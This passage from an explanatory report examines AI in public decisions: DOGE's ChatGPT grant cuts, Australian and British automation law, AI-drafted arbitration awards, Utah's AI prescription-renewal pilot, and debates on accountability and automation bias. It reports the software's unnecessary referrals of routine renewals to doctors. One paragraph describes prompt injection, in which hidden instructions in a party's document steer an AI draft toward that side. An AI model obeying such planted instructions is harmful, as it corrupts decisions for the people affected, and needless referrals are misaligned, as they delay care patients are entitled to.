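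McDonald's name was on decisions that he had in effect delegated to DOGE, and DOGE had in turn delegated part of the sorting to ChatGPT. It is harder to judge how much the software decided. DOGE asked about any relation "at all" to DEI, and a great deal of modern history could be said to have one, so DOGE's choice of question probably mattered more than ChatGPT's reasoning about any one grant.

Judge Colleen McMahon of the federal court in Manhattan ruled against the government on 7 May 2026. She held that DOGE officials had "exercised decisive authority" over the choice of grants, according to SDNY Blog's *“The Devil Made Me Do It” Defense Rejected*, and that no law gave them that authority. The Washington Post's *Judge rules DOGE’s cuts to humanities grants were unconstitutional* (2026) reports that she also found they had violated the First Amendment by discriminating based on viewpoint,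 and had violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection.

The judgment declared the terminations "without legal effect", as quoted in *Federal Judge Rules to Restore National Endowment of the Arts Funding* (2026) from the American Council of Learned Societies, one of the plaintiffs. McMahon also permanently barred the government from enforcing them, according to Bloomberg Government's *Mass Termination of Humanities Grants Deemed Unlawful, Enjoined* (2026).

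ChatGPT's part in the selection did not shield the officials, because the judge attributed the choices to the people who had used it. But the ruling does not ban using AI to review grants. An NEH chairman who used ChatGPT to find grantees with overdue reports, and then checked each file, would face neither of the main objections. Using it to find disfavoured opinions would still violate the First Amendment, however carefully the chairman read the answers.

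### New rules in Australia and Britain

More than three years after the royal commission's report, Australia still lacks the general framework the commission recommended. Public consultation closed in January 2025. The government has since put the Attorney-General in charge of the work as part of a new set of AI safety priorities, according to iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making*. By November 2026 the government had set no date for a draft, according to Tin Tức TTXVN's *Lo ngại rủi ro khi AI tham gia quyết định hành chính* (2026).

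People often can't find out whether a computer decided their case. The country's information commissioner looked at 23 agencies with statutory authority to automate decisions and found that only four disclosed doing so, IDM reported. From 10 December 2026, privacy policies must disclose the kinds of significant decision that computer programs make, or help make, using personal information.

Australia has automated more. In November 2025 it made an Integrated Assessment Tool compulsory for deciding how much home care older people receive. Human assessors visit the applicant and enter the data, but they cannot override the result. Some people whose health had worsened asked for a reassessment and were given less support, iTnews reported, and the health department had received 834 requests for internal review by the time a Senate inquiry took evidence. The Senate has passed a bill to make the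 tool support assessors' professional judgment instead of replacing it, but the lower house has not. A Senate committee has since called for a power to override such algorithms, according to HeadTopics' *Senate Recommends Review of Aged Care Co-Payments and Algorithm Oversight*.

A bill on the National Disability Insurance Scheme, which funds support for disabled Australians, goes well beyond section 6A. As introduced, it would let computers make "evaluative determinations", including those that require exercising a discretion or forming a state of mind. This is almost the reverse of the German rule, and it would supply by statute the mental element that the judges found missing in *Pintarich*. Ed Santow, a former human rights commissioner, objected that the bill would make automated decisions harder to review. Parliament passed it in August 2026 (Weisenberger 2026, *Robodebt encore?*).

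Kate Chaney, an independent member of parliament, introduced a bill in September that would instead restrict automated decisions. According to OPAX's *Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026* (2026), it would generally stop agencies from automating discretionary judgments and would require them to assess risks and explain automated decisions to the people affected. The House of Representatives has not yet passed the bill.

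British data protection law, following Article 22 of the EU's GDPR, used to allow significant decisions by computer alone only in limited circumstances. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 relaxed that general rule by letting organisations make most such decisions if they tell the people affected and let them object and obtain human intervention. Tighter limits remain for sensitive data such as health records. The change matters less for benefits than for other decisions, because the old rule already allowed automation authorised by statute, and section 2 authorises it for benefits.

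Another British law of 2025 lets the benefits department require banks to look for accounts that suggest a claimant may not qualify. Like Robodebt, the scheme compares financial records with what claimants have reported. Ministers promised that an official would make any decision based on a match. How well this protects claimants largely depends on whether officials investigate the match or simply accept it.

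### The case for automation

Automation has clear advantages where the rule is simple and the facts are known. HWL Ebsworth lists speed, efficient use of staff, reliability with large volumes of data, and consistency. Speed matters to someone who has lost a job and has rent to pay. Consistency matters because two officials may treat the same claim differently, and one official may treat it differently when tired. Traffic lights, which German law classes as automated administrative decisions, are an example where drivers would not want an official to assess each car individually.

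Automating routine claims can also improve the decisions that humans still make, if staff spend the time saved on difficult claims. A government that dismisses those staff instead will have fewer people to notice when the computer is wrong.

Caputo (2025), in *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, points to evidence that algorithms sometimes decide better than people, for example in predicting which defendants will miss court or reoffend if released on bail. He adds that a fault in an algorithm is often easier to correct than a person's habits. Robodebt partly supports this. Averaging took years to stop because officials defended it, but once they gave up, one instruction ended it everywhere. Retraining thousands of officials with the same bad habit would have been slower.

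Germany's ban on automating discretion is a sensible limit, but it would not by itself have prevented Robodebt, because calculating a debt from a person's income involves no discretion. The rule about facts a computer would miss is more relevant, because Tran could have told Centrelink when he lost his job.

Governments could also automate payments more freely than demands for money. If a computer wrongly approves a claim, the state loses a sum that it can usually afford and may later recover, whereas a person wrongly billed $6,435 may have no savings at all. An agency could let software approve straightforward claims within minutes but require an official to check the evidence before it sends anyone a bill or an accusation of fraud. The agency would save less than with full automation, but most people would get their money sooner and far fewer would be billed for money they don't owe.

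## Arbitration awards and prescriptions: work reserved for qualified humans

Arbitration awards and prescriptions get their legal authority from the person who signs them. Parties to an arbitration agree to accept the decision of the person they appoint, and a pharmacist normally needs a licensed prescriber's authority to dispense prescription drugs. AI systems now do much of the work on some awards and prescriptions, and a qualified human signs the result. The American Arbitration Association (AAA), which administers private disputes, keeps a human in charge of every award in its AI-led procedure. Utah has gone further and set conditions under which doctors may stop checking prescription renewals before they reach the pharmacy.

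### An award drafted by software

Since November 2025 the AAA has offered its AI-led procedure for construction disputes that have two parties and need no witnesses. Brodies LLP's *Could AI Adjudicators Become A Reality?* (2026) describes the steps:

1. The party bringing the claim submits a short overview of the issues, and the other party has 10 business days to send a short response.
2. Each side submits its full case, with documents and legal authorities.
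3. The AI system identifies the main issues and summarises each side's position.
4. Each side checks the summary of its own case and points out mistakes.
5. The system drafts a decision.
6. A human arbitrator reviews and corrects the draft, then issues the final award.

The AAA says it trained the system on more than 1,500 construction awards.

The fourth step catches only some kinds of mistake. Suppose a roofing firm claims $60,000 for extra work under a contract that required it to give notice within 14 days. If the summary gives the wrong date for the notice, the firm can correct it. But the draft might also wrongly treat late notice as barring the claim, when under the contract it only reduces the payment. The parties comment only on the summaries, so only the arbitrator can catch that mistake before the award is final.

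Brodies, a British law firm, considers an arbitrator who works from an AI draft to be in much the same position as a traditional one, with access to everything the parties submitted. That is true if the arbitrator reads all the submissions, but doing so takes up much of the time the draft was supposed to save. Brodies also warns of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when the evidence or one's own judgment weighs against it. A coherent draft already reflects a choice about which issues matter before the arbitrator starts work. The parties could also respond to the draft, but they would then be arguing the same points twice.

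A dishonest party might also try prompt injection, hiding instructions to the AI system inside a document. People have already tried this on courts in Brazil and the United States, according to Brodies. An arbitrator who reads only the visible text could miss the instructions and not know why the AI system's draft favours one side.

### Awards under challenge

Parties who choose the AAA's procedure have agreed to an AI draft, and their consent largely overcomes the rule that someone given authority may not pass it on. An arbitrator who uses AI without telling anyone does not have that consent.

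A customer of Valve, which runs the online video game store Steam, makes this complaint in *LaPaglia v. Valve*. According to Globes, the arbitrator heard ten days of evidence in December 2024 on claims by several customers. During a break, he told the lawyers that he hoped to finish the award before a trip to the Galapagos Islands. He issued it in the first week of 2025, soon after the final written arguments, and left for the trip the same day.

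The customer, who lost, asked a federal court in California to set the award aside. He argues that it relies on incorrect facts, some of which nobody had raised in the case, and that this suggests the use of AI. He also had ChatGPT review the award, and the review supported his suspicion. This is weak evidence, because chatbots are unreliable at recognising AI-written text, and lawyers also write vague and repetitive prose without AI.

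Courts can set aside an arbitration award on only a few grounds, and factual error is generally not one of them. The customer therefore argues that the arbitrator exceeded his authority. American courts have set aside awards where an arbitrator outsourced the decision to another person, and the customer contends that outsourcing it to software is no different. The court had not ruled by 16 August 2026.

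His argument is strong if the software reached the conclusion, because the parties had agreed to this arbitrator's judgment. It is much weaker if the arbitrator decided the case himself and used software to write up his reasons, though the finished award may look the same in both cases.

A Canadian decision has set aside an award for overreliance on AI. Law360's *AI Use In Arbitration Faces Red-Line Questions* describes the decision as apparently novel, and asks how much reliance is too much and how anyone could detect overreliance without an obvious sign such as an invented citation. Detection will probably get harder, because better models produce fewer invented facts for the losing party to find.

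Disclosure is more practical than detection. Brodies cites a 2019 Scottish case, *Babcock Marine (Clyde) Ltd v HS Barrier Coatings Ltd*, in which a decision-maker received substantial help from a quantity surveyor, an expert in building costs, and did not declare it as his contract required. The court held that this was a potential breach of natural justice, the basic rules of a fair hearing. Brodies suggests that a court could treat undisclosed help from AI similarly, and advises decision-makers to tell the parties whenever AI will affect the substance of a decision.

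### Rules that require a human

The *Babcock* case concerned adjudication, a fast procedure for British construction disputes. An adjudicator's decision binds the parties until a court or arbitrator finally settles the dispute, so that payments continue during the building work. The Housing Grants, Construction and Regeneration Act 1996, which gives parties the right to adjudication, does not require the adjudicator to be a natural person. But two widely used sets of rules do: the Scheme for Construction Contracts, which applies when a contract has no adequate procedure of its own, and the JCT family of standard contracts.

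NEC4, another family of standard contracts, requires the adjudicator to give reasons. Brodies thinks courts might refuse to accept an AI system's text as reasons, because there is no thought process behind it to examine. This seems doubtful, since courts also judge a human adjudicator's reasons by reading them. Still, anyone who wanted an AI adjudicator would have to write a special contract and hope that a court would enforce the result. Britain also has no equivalent of the AAA's collection of awards to train a system on, because adjudications are confidential and no single institution keeps the decisions.

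In some courts, judges may use AI as an aid but must make the decision themselves. In March 2026, Israel's Director of the Courts published an ethical code for judges ahead of the introduction of an AI system based on Google's Gemini. The code encourages judges to save time with such tools but treats the tools as auxiliary, and it stresses human supervision, human responsibility and judicial independence. A judge could ask for help with a long file but could not adopt the system's verdict in place of a decision. An arbitration award is much harder to overturn than a court judgment, which the losing party can usually appeal, so a mistake that an arbitrator misses in an AI draft may last longer than the same mistake in a judgment.

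### Prescription renewals in Utah

On 6 January 2026 the Utah Department of Commerce announced that Doctronic, a New York start-up, would become "the first AI to legally prescribe routine refills" (*Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals*, 2026). Utah used a regulatory sandbox, as Delaware proposes to do for AI-run companies. The state's AI office and its licensing division had signed a 12-month contract with Doctronic in October 2025. The contract, published as the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), lets Doctronic's software authorise renewals, and the division promises not to treat this as unlicensed practice.

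Patients prove their identity and photograph the label or bottle of a drug that a clinician has already prescribed. The software checks a prescription network for a more recent prescription. Patients then answer questions about whether the drug is working and about side effects, allergies, other medicines, recent illnesses and any laboratory tests they should have had. If the software finds no problem, it can recommend a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days, but it can't start a new drug or change a dose.

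The software must pass a case to a doctor if the facts are complicated or conflicting, or if the patient may have a complication from the drug. Patients can ask for a doctor at any point. Pharmacists can see that a renewal came from an AI system and can refer it to a doctor. Each patient may renew a drug only a limited number of times before seeing a clinician in person or by video. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* reports a temporary price of $4 per renewal, compared with $39 for a video visit with one of Doctronic's doctors.

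The original list has about 190 drugs, including common treatments for high blood pressure, diabetes, asthma and depression, as well as contraceptives. It excludes controlled substances, injections and drugs for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder. Becker's also reports that it excludes drugs for pain management, but ibuprofen and naproxen are on it. The list also includes the blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban, which can cause dangerous bleeding. The state has since removed two drugs: flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats, and butalbital, a sedative found in some headache pills.

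Utah can waive only its own rules. Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that federal law technically doesn't allow AI programs to handle prescriptions either, but the Food and Drug Administration has signalled it does not plan to intervene. The trial therefore depends on the agency continuing not to intervene.

### When doctors stop checking first

Under the original agreement, a doctor would review every renewal for the first 250 patients before it went to the pharmacy. For the next 1,000 patients, the software would send renewals directly to the pharmacy and doctors would review all of them afterwards. After that, doctors would review 5–10% of renewals each month. The second phase moves renewals from the third of the five steps to the fourth, because patients can collect the drug before a doctor has reviewed the renewal.

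The state later made the first phase stricter. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, each group of medications now needs its own 250 prescriptions before it can advance, and the office must approve the move. Under a single combined count, Doctronic could have qualified to renew blood thinners without review after 250 renewals of allergy pills.

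Utah has used similar phases for other companies. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy lets Legion Health's software renew prescriptions for some psychiatric drugs. Nolla Health's software goes further and writes initial prescriptions for acne. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026) reports that Nolla began on 5 October with eight creams and gels. The Pulse of NH's *Utah medical company announces ‘AI-powered prescriptions’* (2026) gives the targets Nolla must meet.

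| | Doctronic | Legion Health | Nolla Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors review before the prescription goes out | 250 prescriptions per medication group | First 250 requests | First 100 patients |
| Doctors review every case afterwards | Next 1,000 patients | Next 1,000 requests | Next 400 patients |
| Doctors review a monthly sample | 5–10% | Random sample | At least 10% |
| Agreement with doctors needed to advance | No figure in the original agreement | Over 98%, then over 99% | 95% |

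Even 250 renewals without a dangerous error would leave a lot of uncertainty. A system that made such errors in 1.2% of renewals would still have about a one in 20 chance of getting through 250 without one. Nolan (2026) reported in *As Utah gives AI the power to prescribe some drugs, physicians warn* that Doctronic's founders expected tens of thousands of patients in the first year. At 20,000 renewals, an error rate of 1.2% would mean 240 dangerous prescriptions. The real rate may be far lower, but a trial of 250 cannot show that. Reviewing all of the next 1,000 cases would be worthwhile, because a clean record would lower the plausible maximum to about 0.3%. In January, Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz described a lighter check, in which doctors would sample 10% of cases once the first 250 were done.

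Doctronic was still in its first phase in August 2026, and Origo's *Már gyógyszert is felírhat a mesterséges intelligencia, de hol az orvos?* (2026) reported in October that a doctor still had to approve every renewal the software recommended. Nolan's article was therefore premature in opening with the claim that an AI system was prescribing with "no doctor required". Doctronic's software had the formal power to authorise renewals, but doctors made the final decisions. The reverse happens when an official signs whatever the computer produces. The trial's original term ended in October, and the trial could continue only if the state extended it. Nolla's first stage had to last at least four weeks, so its software could have begun prescribing without prior review in November if it met its targets and the state approved.

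### What the first five months measured

In May 2026, Utah published results from Doctronic's first five months. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the software recommended renewal in 72% of cases and that doctors agreed with 91% of those recommendations. In the other 9%, the first doctor wanted more information. A second doctor reviewed these cases and usually agreed with the software's recommendation, so at least one doctor accepted 97% of the recommended renewals.

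The software referred the other 28% of cases to a doctor instead of renewing the prescription. Doctors agreed with 69% of these referrals and considered 31% too cautious.

At these rates, the software recommends 720 renewals for every 1,000 requests. The first doctor accepts about 655 of them and questions 65. After the second opinion, about 22 remain that neither doctor would approve on the information available. The software refers the other 280 requests, about 87 of them unnecessarily. Most of its errors are therefore unnecessary referrals, which are better than unwarranted renewals, although a patient who runs out of blood pressure tablets can also come to harm. Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more. That would reduce unnecessary referrals but could also increase renewals that doctors would reject.

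These figures need caution, because Doctronic's own physicians did the reviewing and Fierce Healthcare describes the sample as small. According to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*, the doctors reviewed the software's recommendations, which could have influenced their answers. They also relied on information the software had collected, so they might not notice a question it should have asked. The 97% figure favors the software even more, because a second doctor looked only at renewals the first had questioned, which could raise the approval rate but not lower it. The state has since begun an independent review.

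The way a company counts agreement could decide when doctors stop checking first. A rate of 91% would miss both Nolla's and Legion's targets, while 97% would meet only Nolla's. According to slides in State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, the state told its medical board that doctors agreed with the software about as often as they agreed with one another. If so, a human doctor might also miss Legion's target. Rates of agreement also count all mistakes equally, but a trial should weigh a missed bleeding ulcer far more heavily than an unnecessary referral. Doctronic did grade its disagreements by risk in its early reports to the state, and rated none above "minor-to-moderate", according to Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*.

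### Why 99.2% was a different test

Doctronic had promoted a much higher figure before the trial, and Nolan reported its claim that the system matched human clinicians' decisions 99.2% of the time. That figure comes from a study co-written by Doctronic's two founders, and it is the share of 500 urgent-care consultations by video or phone in which the software's treatment plan "aligned" with the clinician's.

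The fall from 99.2% to 91% doesn't show that the software got worse, because the two figures measure different tasks. The urgent care study compared two treatment plans for new complaints, such as a sore throat. The doctors in Utah judged whether the available information showed it was safe to renew a drug the patient already takes. A system could be good at choosing a treatment for a sore throat and still fail to ask about a blood test that is six months overdue.

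The study also appears to have used a loose standard for counting treatment plans as aligned. The software's leading diagnosis matched the clinician's in only 405 of the 500 cases (81%), but the treatments counted as aligned in 496, including at least 91 cases where the diagnoses differed. This can make sense, because two kinds of viral infection may both call for rest and fluids. But it makes the 99.2% agreement on treatment a poor guide to how often the software would be right about a blood thinner.

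### Access and the missed visit

In its proposal to the state, Doctronic argued that all but five of Utah's counties have a shortage of primary care doctors in at least part of the county. Some rural patients wait weeks or drive long distances, and people who can't easily renew a prescription may stop taking the drug. Matt Pavelle, Doctronic's other founder, told Fierce Healthcare that Americans' failure to take their medicines causes 125,000 preventable deaths a year, and that about 30% of the problem is due to difficulty getting the prescription. A renewal that costs $4 and takes less than half an hour could help some of these people.

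Drug Topics' *Utah Launches Pilot Program for AI Chatbot to Renew Prescriptions* (2026) notes that patients need internet access and must photograph an old label, which may exclude people who are less comfortable with technology. About three months into the pilot, the state still had no robust evidence of benefit because it had put off most measurements of it until later phases.

On 20 April, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called for the trial's immediate suspension, having learned of it only after it had started. The board argued that every refill requires a clinician to reassess the patient, and that people who keep refilling without reassessment may stay on outdated treatment for months or years. Daniel Aaron, a physician and legal scholar at the University of Utah, said in Straight Arrow News' *Paging Dr. Algorithm* that a patient who comes in for a renewal might mention a headache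 or a rash, and a clinician would consider whether the drug had caused it.

Doctronic replies that doctors often renew prescriptions without speaking to the patient. This is the best argument for the trial, because it compares the software with the care patients actually get. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) makes a similar comparison, considering whether Doctronic should need access to a patient's existing medical records and what information doctors usually have when they renew. A system that asks about side effects every time may well be safer than a busy clinic that asks nothing, but without the records it depends heavily on patients who may not know which facts matter.

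Michelle Mello, a health law professor at Stanford, raises an objection in *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) that would hold even if the software never made a mistake. Doctors use the expiry of a prescription to bring patients in and check on other health problems. If the software correctly renews an allergy drug, the patient could miss a visit at which a doctor would have found high blood pressure. Utah limits repeated renewals, which reduces this risk, but how much depends on the number each patient may have.

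The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) replied to the board the next day and kept the trial going, pointing out that a doctor was still reviewing every refill. That was a good answer for the first phase, but not for the second. Public Citizen (2026), a consumer group, warned in May that human review under such plans becomes "episodic rather than continuous". The board has since gained more influence. It now has a working group that meets the AI office, and a physician it chose oversees the reviews of Nolla's prescriptions.

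### A doctor's name on an unread prescription

Every renewal carries a licensed doctor's name, and will continue to do so after doctors stop reviewing renewals in advance. According to the state's FAQ, a doctor approves each refill "either directly or through the protocol" that doctors set for the software. In the second phase, the named doctor may therefore know nothing about the patient when the pharmacist hands over the drug.

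In the original agreement, the licensing division also promises not to discipline that doctor merely for being the named prescriber and relying on the software, as long as the doctor has no direct contact with the patient or another provider. This promise is hard to reconcile with the state's assurance that professional licensing standards are "untouched". A doctor's signature is a safeguard partly because a careless doctor can lose the right to practise, and the agreement removes much of that threat for renewals the doctor never saw.

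Patients can still sue. Suppose Elena Ruiz, who takes apixaban, develops a stomach ulcer, and the software renews her prescription without detecting it. If a doctor reviewed and approved the renewal, she can bring an ordinary malpractice claim against the doctor. If no doctor reviewed it, the named doctor may argue that she was never their patient, and her claim against Doctronic becomes more important. A court could attribute the software's decision to the company, as the tribunal did with Air Canada's chatbot, but it would also have to decide whether to hold the company to the standard of a careful doctor or to some other standard for software. Mello told Marketplace (*Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI*, 2026) that courts haven't worked this out, "mostly because they have not been asked to yet".

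Doctronic has malpractice insurance that, according to Becker's, holds the software to the same standard of accountability as a physician. If Ruiz won, the insurance would make her more likely to collect, although a court would not have to apply the policy's standard. Mello pointed out that Doctronic's terms of service originally disclaimed liability for the system. The state now forbids companies in its trials from broadly disclaiming liability for medical harm, and requires them to carry insurance or show that they can cover the cost.

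Utah had about 40 new proposals for health trials awaiting evaluation when it presented its slides to the medical board. It asked the board to assess several long-term ways of regulating medical AI. One, modelled on physician licensing, would require training evaluated by the Food and Drug Administration and a "digital residency" under state supervision. If Utah licensed the software itself, prescriptions might no longer need to carry the name of a doctor who hadn't read them, but patients would still need a person or company to sue.

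## Who answers for the decision, and whether human review works

One family of arguments for restricting what people may delegate to machines holds that anyone affected by a decision should be able to find the person who made it, hear their reasons and hold them to account. These arguments are motivated by cases like that of a doctor who never read a prescription issued in her name, which makes her a poor candidate for blame if the drug harms a patient.

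### The responsibility gap

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, starts from the principle that people are responsible only for what they control, which requires knowing the relevant facts and being free to choose between alternatives. With ordinary machines, it is clear who is responsible, because the maker specifies how the machine will behave and the operator can rely on that. For example, the person who lit a candle is responsible if it burns down a house in normal use, but the manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes.

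Machines that learn during use don't fit this division. Matthias gives the example of an office lift that adapts to the traffic in its building and one day leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, making him miss an important meeting. The manufacturer could not have predicted the delay, because the lift had changed its own settings since it left the factory. Nobody in the building chose it either. The failure doesn't prove that the lift was defective, since a system that learns by trial and error has to make errors. Matthias concludes that nobody had enough control to deserve the blame. He argues that society must either give up such machines, which he thinks unrealistic, or accept a gap in responsibility.

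Unlike the lift, most current AI models don't keep learning after release, but the argument still applies to them because their developers can't predict everything they will do. Punishing the machine would not help, because it has no property to lose and, as far as anyone knows, cannot suffer.

Matthias's argument is more convincing about blame than about compensation. He treats moral and legal responsibility together, but the law often makes people pay for harm they did not foresee, as when an employer pays for a driver's carelessness. He accepts that insurance and taxes can spread the cost of accidents that are nobody's fault. But money can't replace penalties such as a minister's resignation or the loss of a doctor's licence, which make sense only if the person could have decided differently.

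### Responsibility for choosing to delegate

In *Agentic AI Is acting, but the law still assumes humans* (April 2026), Artzt, a lawyer, and deVadoss, an AI researcher, agree that the law is hard to apply when no human takes the critical step. They argue that an organisation's legal duties should follow from an earlier step, its choice to let an AI agent act without prior human review. On this view, the owner of Matthias's building would have duties because they chose a lift that learns, even though they did not choose to strand the executive.

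American law is moving the same way. Baker McKenzie's *United States legal accountability for AI agents* (2026) finds that accountability generally falls on the people and organisations behind an AI agent. Its evidence includes California's ban on blaming a system's autonomy and a June 2026 presidential order requiring the Department of Justice to prioritise cases against bad actors who use AI agents.

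The rule is harder to apply when many firms supply parts of one system. Agency law treats even a long chain of agents as a series of principal-agent pairs. But *AI Agents are not ready* points out that trainers, hosts, developers, tool providers and users all shape what an AI agent does.

Suppose Northgate Lettings uses an AI agent to screen tenants. One company trained the model, another hosts it, a third supplies court records and a fourth built the workflow. The records company attaches another man's eviction to an applicant called David Osei. The model repeats the eviction as fact, no step in the workflow compares dates of birth, and the agent rejects Osei within seconds. Each supplier has a defence. The records company warned that a name can match more than one person, the model accurately summarised the file it received, and the workflow followed Northgate's instructions.

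Under Artzt and deVadoss's rule, Osei doesn't need to know any of this. He can claim against Northgate because it let the agent reject people, and Northgate can then try to recover the money from its suppliers. Artzt and deVadoss want the firms to agree explicitly in advance how they share responsibility, so that courts don't have to work it out afterwards. This arrangement helps Osei more than Northgate, because a small letting agency can rarely negotiate with a large AI developer and may have accepted terms that exclude the developer's liability.

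Osei also can't use the rule until it is written into law. In an ordinary negligence claim he would have to prove that somebody was careless, and The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence* notes that AI agents can produce results nobody programmed or anticipated. All five companies might have taken reasonable care. A rule that made Northgate liable without proof of fault would let him recover damages anyway, provided Northgate had money or insurance.

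Legislatures can also create a gap in accountability deliberately. *The Fiduciary Vacuum* (Erskine 2026) describes family trusts in American states that compete for trust business. The person who directs the investments may not be a fiduciary, the trustee is not liable for following that person's directions, and the beneficiaries may not know that the trust exists. If the director follows an AI platform into a ruinous investment, the beneficiaries may have no practical claim against anyone. The same would be true if the director had followed any other bad advice, because the problem comes from the trust laws, which the states could repeal.

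### Reasons that a person can challenge

A damages claim comes after the harm. Due process, the American constitutional guarantee of fair procedure, is supposed to prevent some of the harm by giving people notice of a decision, reasons for it and a chance to contest it. In *Technological Due Process* (2008), Citron argued that automation weakens these protections. People who receive a poor explanation may never ask for a hearing. Those who do may face a hearing officer who presumes the computer is right. Some systems also keep no record of the facts and rules behind a result.

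The cost of investigating a program makes this worse. Under a 1976 Supreme Court case, *Mathews v. Eldridge*, American courts decide how much procedure people are owed partly by comparing costs with benefits. Suppose an expert would charge $40,000 to find out why a program cut one claimant's benefits by $2,000. No hearing officer would order that for one claimant. But if the same fault had cut 1,000 people's benefits by that much, the investigation could recover $2 million. Citron thinks the test works badly when a large one-off cost brings benefits across many cases.

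Programmers can also change the law by accident when they translate it into code. In *The Automated Administrative State*, Calo and Citron (2021) describe how Colorado's benefits system applied more than 900 rules that had never gone through public consultation. The system ended breast cancer patients' medical cover by applying income and asset limits that no law authorised, and it required staff to ask applicants whether they were beggars.

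Language models resolve part of Citron's complaint, because they can write a clear explanation of every decision at almost no cost. An explanation helps a claimant if it states the facts and the rule that led to the result, since the claimant can then dispute either. But a model can also write a plausible justification from reasons that did not produce the result, so an agency would have to show that changing the stated facts changes the decision.

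### Power given for expertise

Arkansas used to send nurses to disabled residents' homes to assess how much care they needed. In 2016 the state decided to use an algorithm instead. It reduced an amputee's care because he had no "foot problems". Nearly half of the recipients were worse off, and some severely disabled people spent hours alone without food, medicine or a way to reach the toilet. Officials admitted in court that they didn't know how the system worked, and that they often lacked the expertise to find the errors that claimants had uncovered. A federal court ordered the state to stop using the algorithm.

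Calo and Citron argue that this is bad procedure and also undermines the case for giving agencies power. The US Constitution gives Congress the power to make laws. The usual justification for delegating so much power to agencies is that they have expertise and can respond flexibly to a complicated world. An agency that adopts a system it doesn't understand gives up the qualities that justified its power. Their argument applies to a whole institution the old maxim that delegated power may not be delegated further.

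This argument, however, depends on the agency not understanding the algorithm. If Arkansas had tested the algorithm against its nurses' assessments, and its staff could have explained and corrected the results, the state would have been using its expertise. Calo and Citron would accept that, since they don't propose a ban and want agencies to adopt technology where it strengthens the case for having agencies.

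### A right to a human decision

A legislature might try to meet all these objections by giving everyone a right to have a human decide. The EU's data protection law contains a version of this right. In 2016 Wisconsin's highest court held that a computer's risk score may not be the determining factor in whether an offender can safely live under supervision in the community. But Huq (2020), in *A Right to a Human Decision*, considers four possible justifications for a general right and rejects them all.

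The first argument for a right to a human decision is accuracy, but humans are not always more accurate. In 2018, under public pressure, Flint, Michigan, stopped using a model that was very good at finding defective water pipes, and the human choices that replaced it found far fewer. The second is people's interest in taking part in decisions and hearing the reasons for them, which Huq also thinks does not justify a general right. The third is that machines judge people by statistics about groups, but humans do this too, and they don't always have evidence about the individual either. The fourth is the wider effect on society. Human involvement can slow a government's use of its powers, for example, but Huq doubts a right that scattered individuals must invoke would do much against a powerful state or company.

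Huq instead proposes a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision", one made by a system that avoids flawed training data and meets its industry's standards. In *A Right to a Better Decision*, published in The Regulatory Review, Cary Coglianese summarizes this as a right to better decisions, whether humans or machines make them.

The case against a general right to a human decision is persuasive for high-volume predictions, such as which pipes to dig up. Huq excluded decisions with a moral element from his argument because he thought machines could not make them in the foreseeable future. Language models now write competent moral arguments, so that limit separates the two kinds of decision less clearly than it did in 2020. A legislature may still want a person to decide whether a parent loses custody, however good the model's argument is.

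The right Huq prefers would also be hard for an individual to use. He retells the story of Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman who was denied housing assistance after an automated background check flagged her by mistake. She could not have audited the software's data, but she got the error corrected because one conscientious person looked into it. People hope for this kind of attention from a human decision, but how often reviewers give it is an empirical question.

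### Automation bias

In 2020 Huq found no strong evidence that people rely too heavily on machine-learning systems. Researchers now have more evidence, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes two forms of automation bias, in which people overlook problems that a system fails to flag or act on its wrong advice. The size of the effect seems to vary with the task, the interface and whether reviewers have to account for their decisions.

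*Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) summarises an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from an AI system. The researchers deliberately made the suggestions wrong in 12 of 40 cases. When the suggestion was wrong, the rate of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

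Even so, the reviewers caught some errors. Suppose a system decides 1,000 cases and gets 50 wrong. Reviewers who performed like the very experienced radiologists would correct about 23 of the 50, and reviewers like the inexperienced ones about 10. But reviewers can also overturn correct decisions. If the experienced group wrongly changed 2.4% of the other 950, they would add about as many errors as they removed.

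That risk is real, because people often reject good advice. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared 1,592 members of the American public with cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. Participants received AI advice that was sometimes wrong. The public followed wrong advice in 9.0% of trials and the cadets in 3.9%, and both groups rejected correct advice more often than they accepted wrong advice. The 9.0% is 143 people out of all 1,592, so the rate among those who received wrong advice may have been higher. The experiment also didn't test whether people miss problems that the system doesn't flag.

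How well human review works seems to depend heavily on the reviewer's situation. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. The four that did not all used experts doing tasks from their own field. Five of the nine that did used online workers, who are paid by the task and had no stake in questions such as whether a criminal would reoffend. The radiologists don't fit this pattern, since they were experts reading mammograms, though no patient was waiting for their answers. An official with a daily quota may have more in common with the online workers than with the experts.

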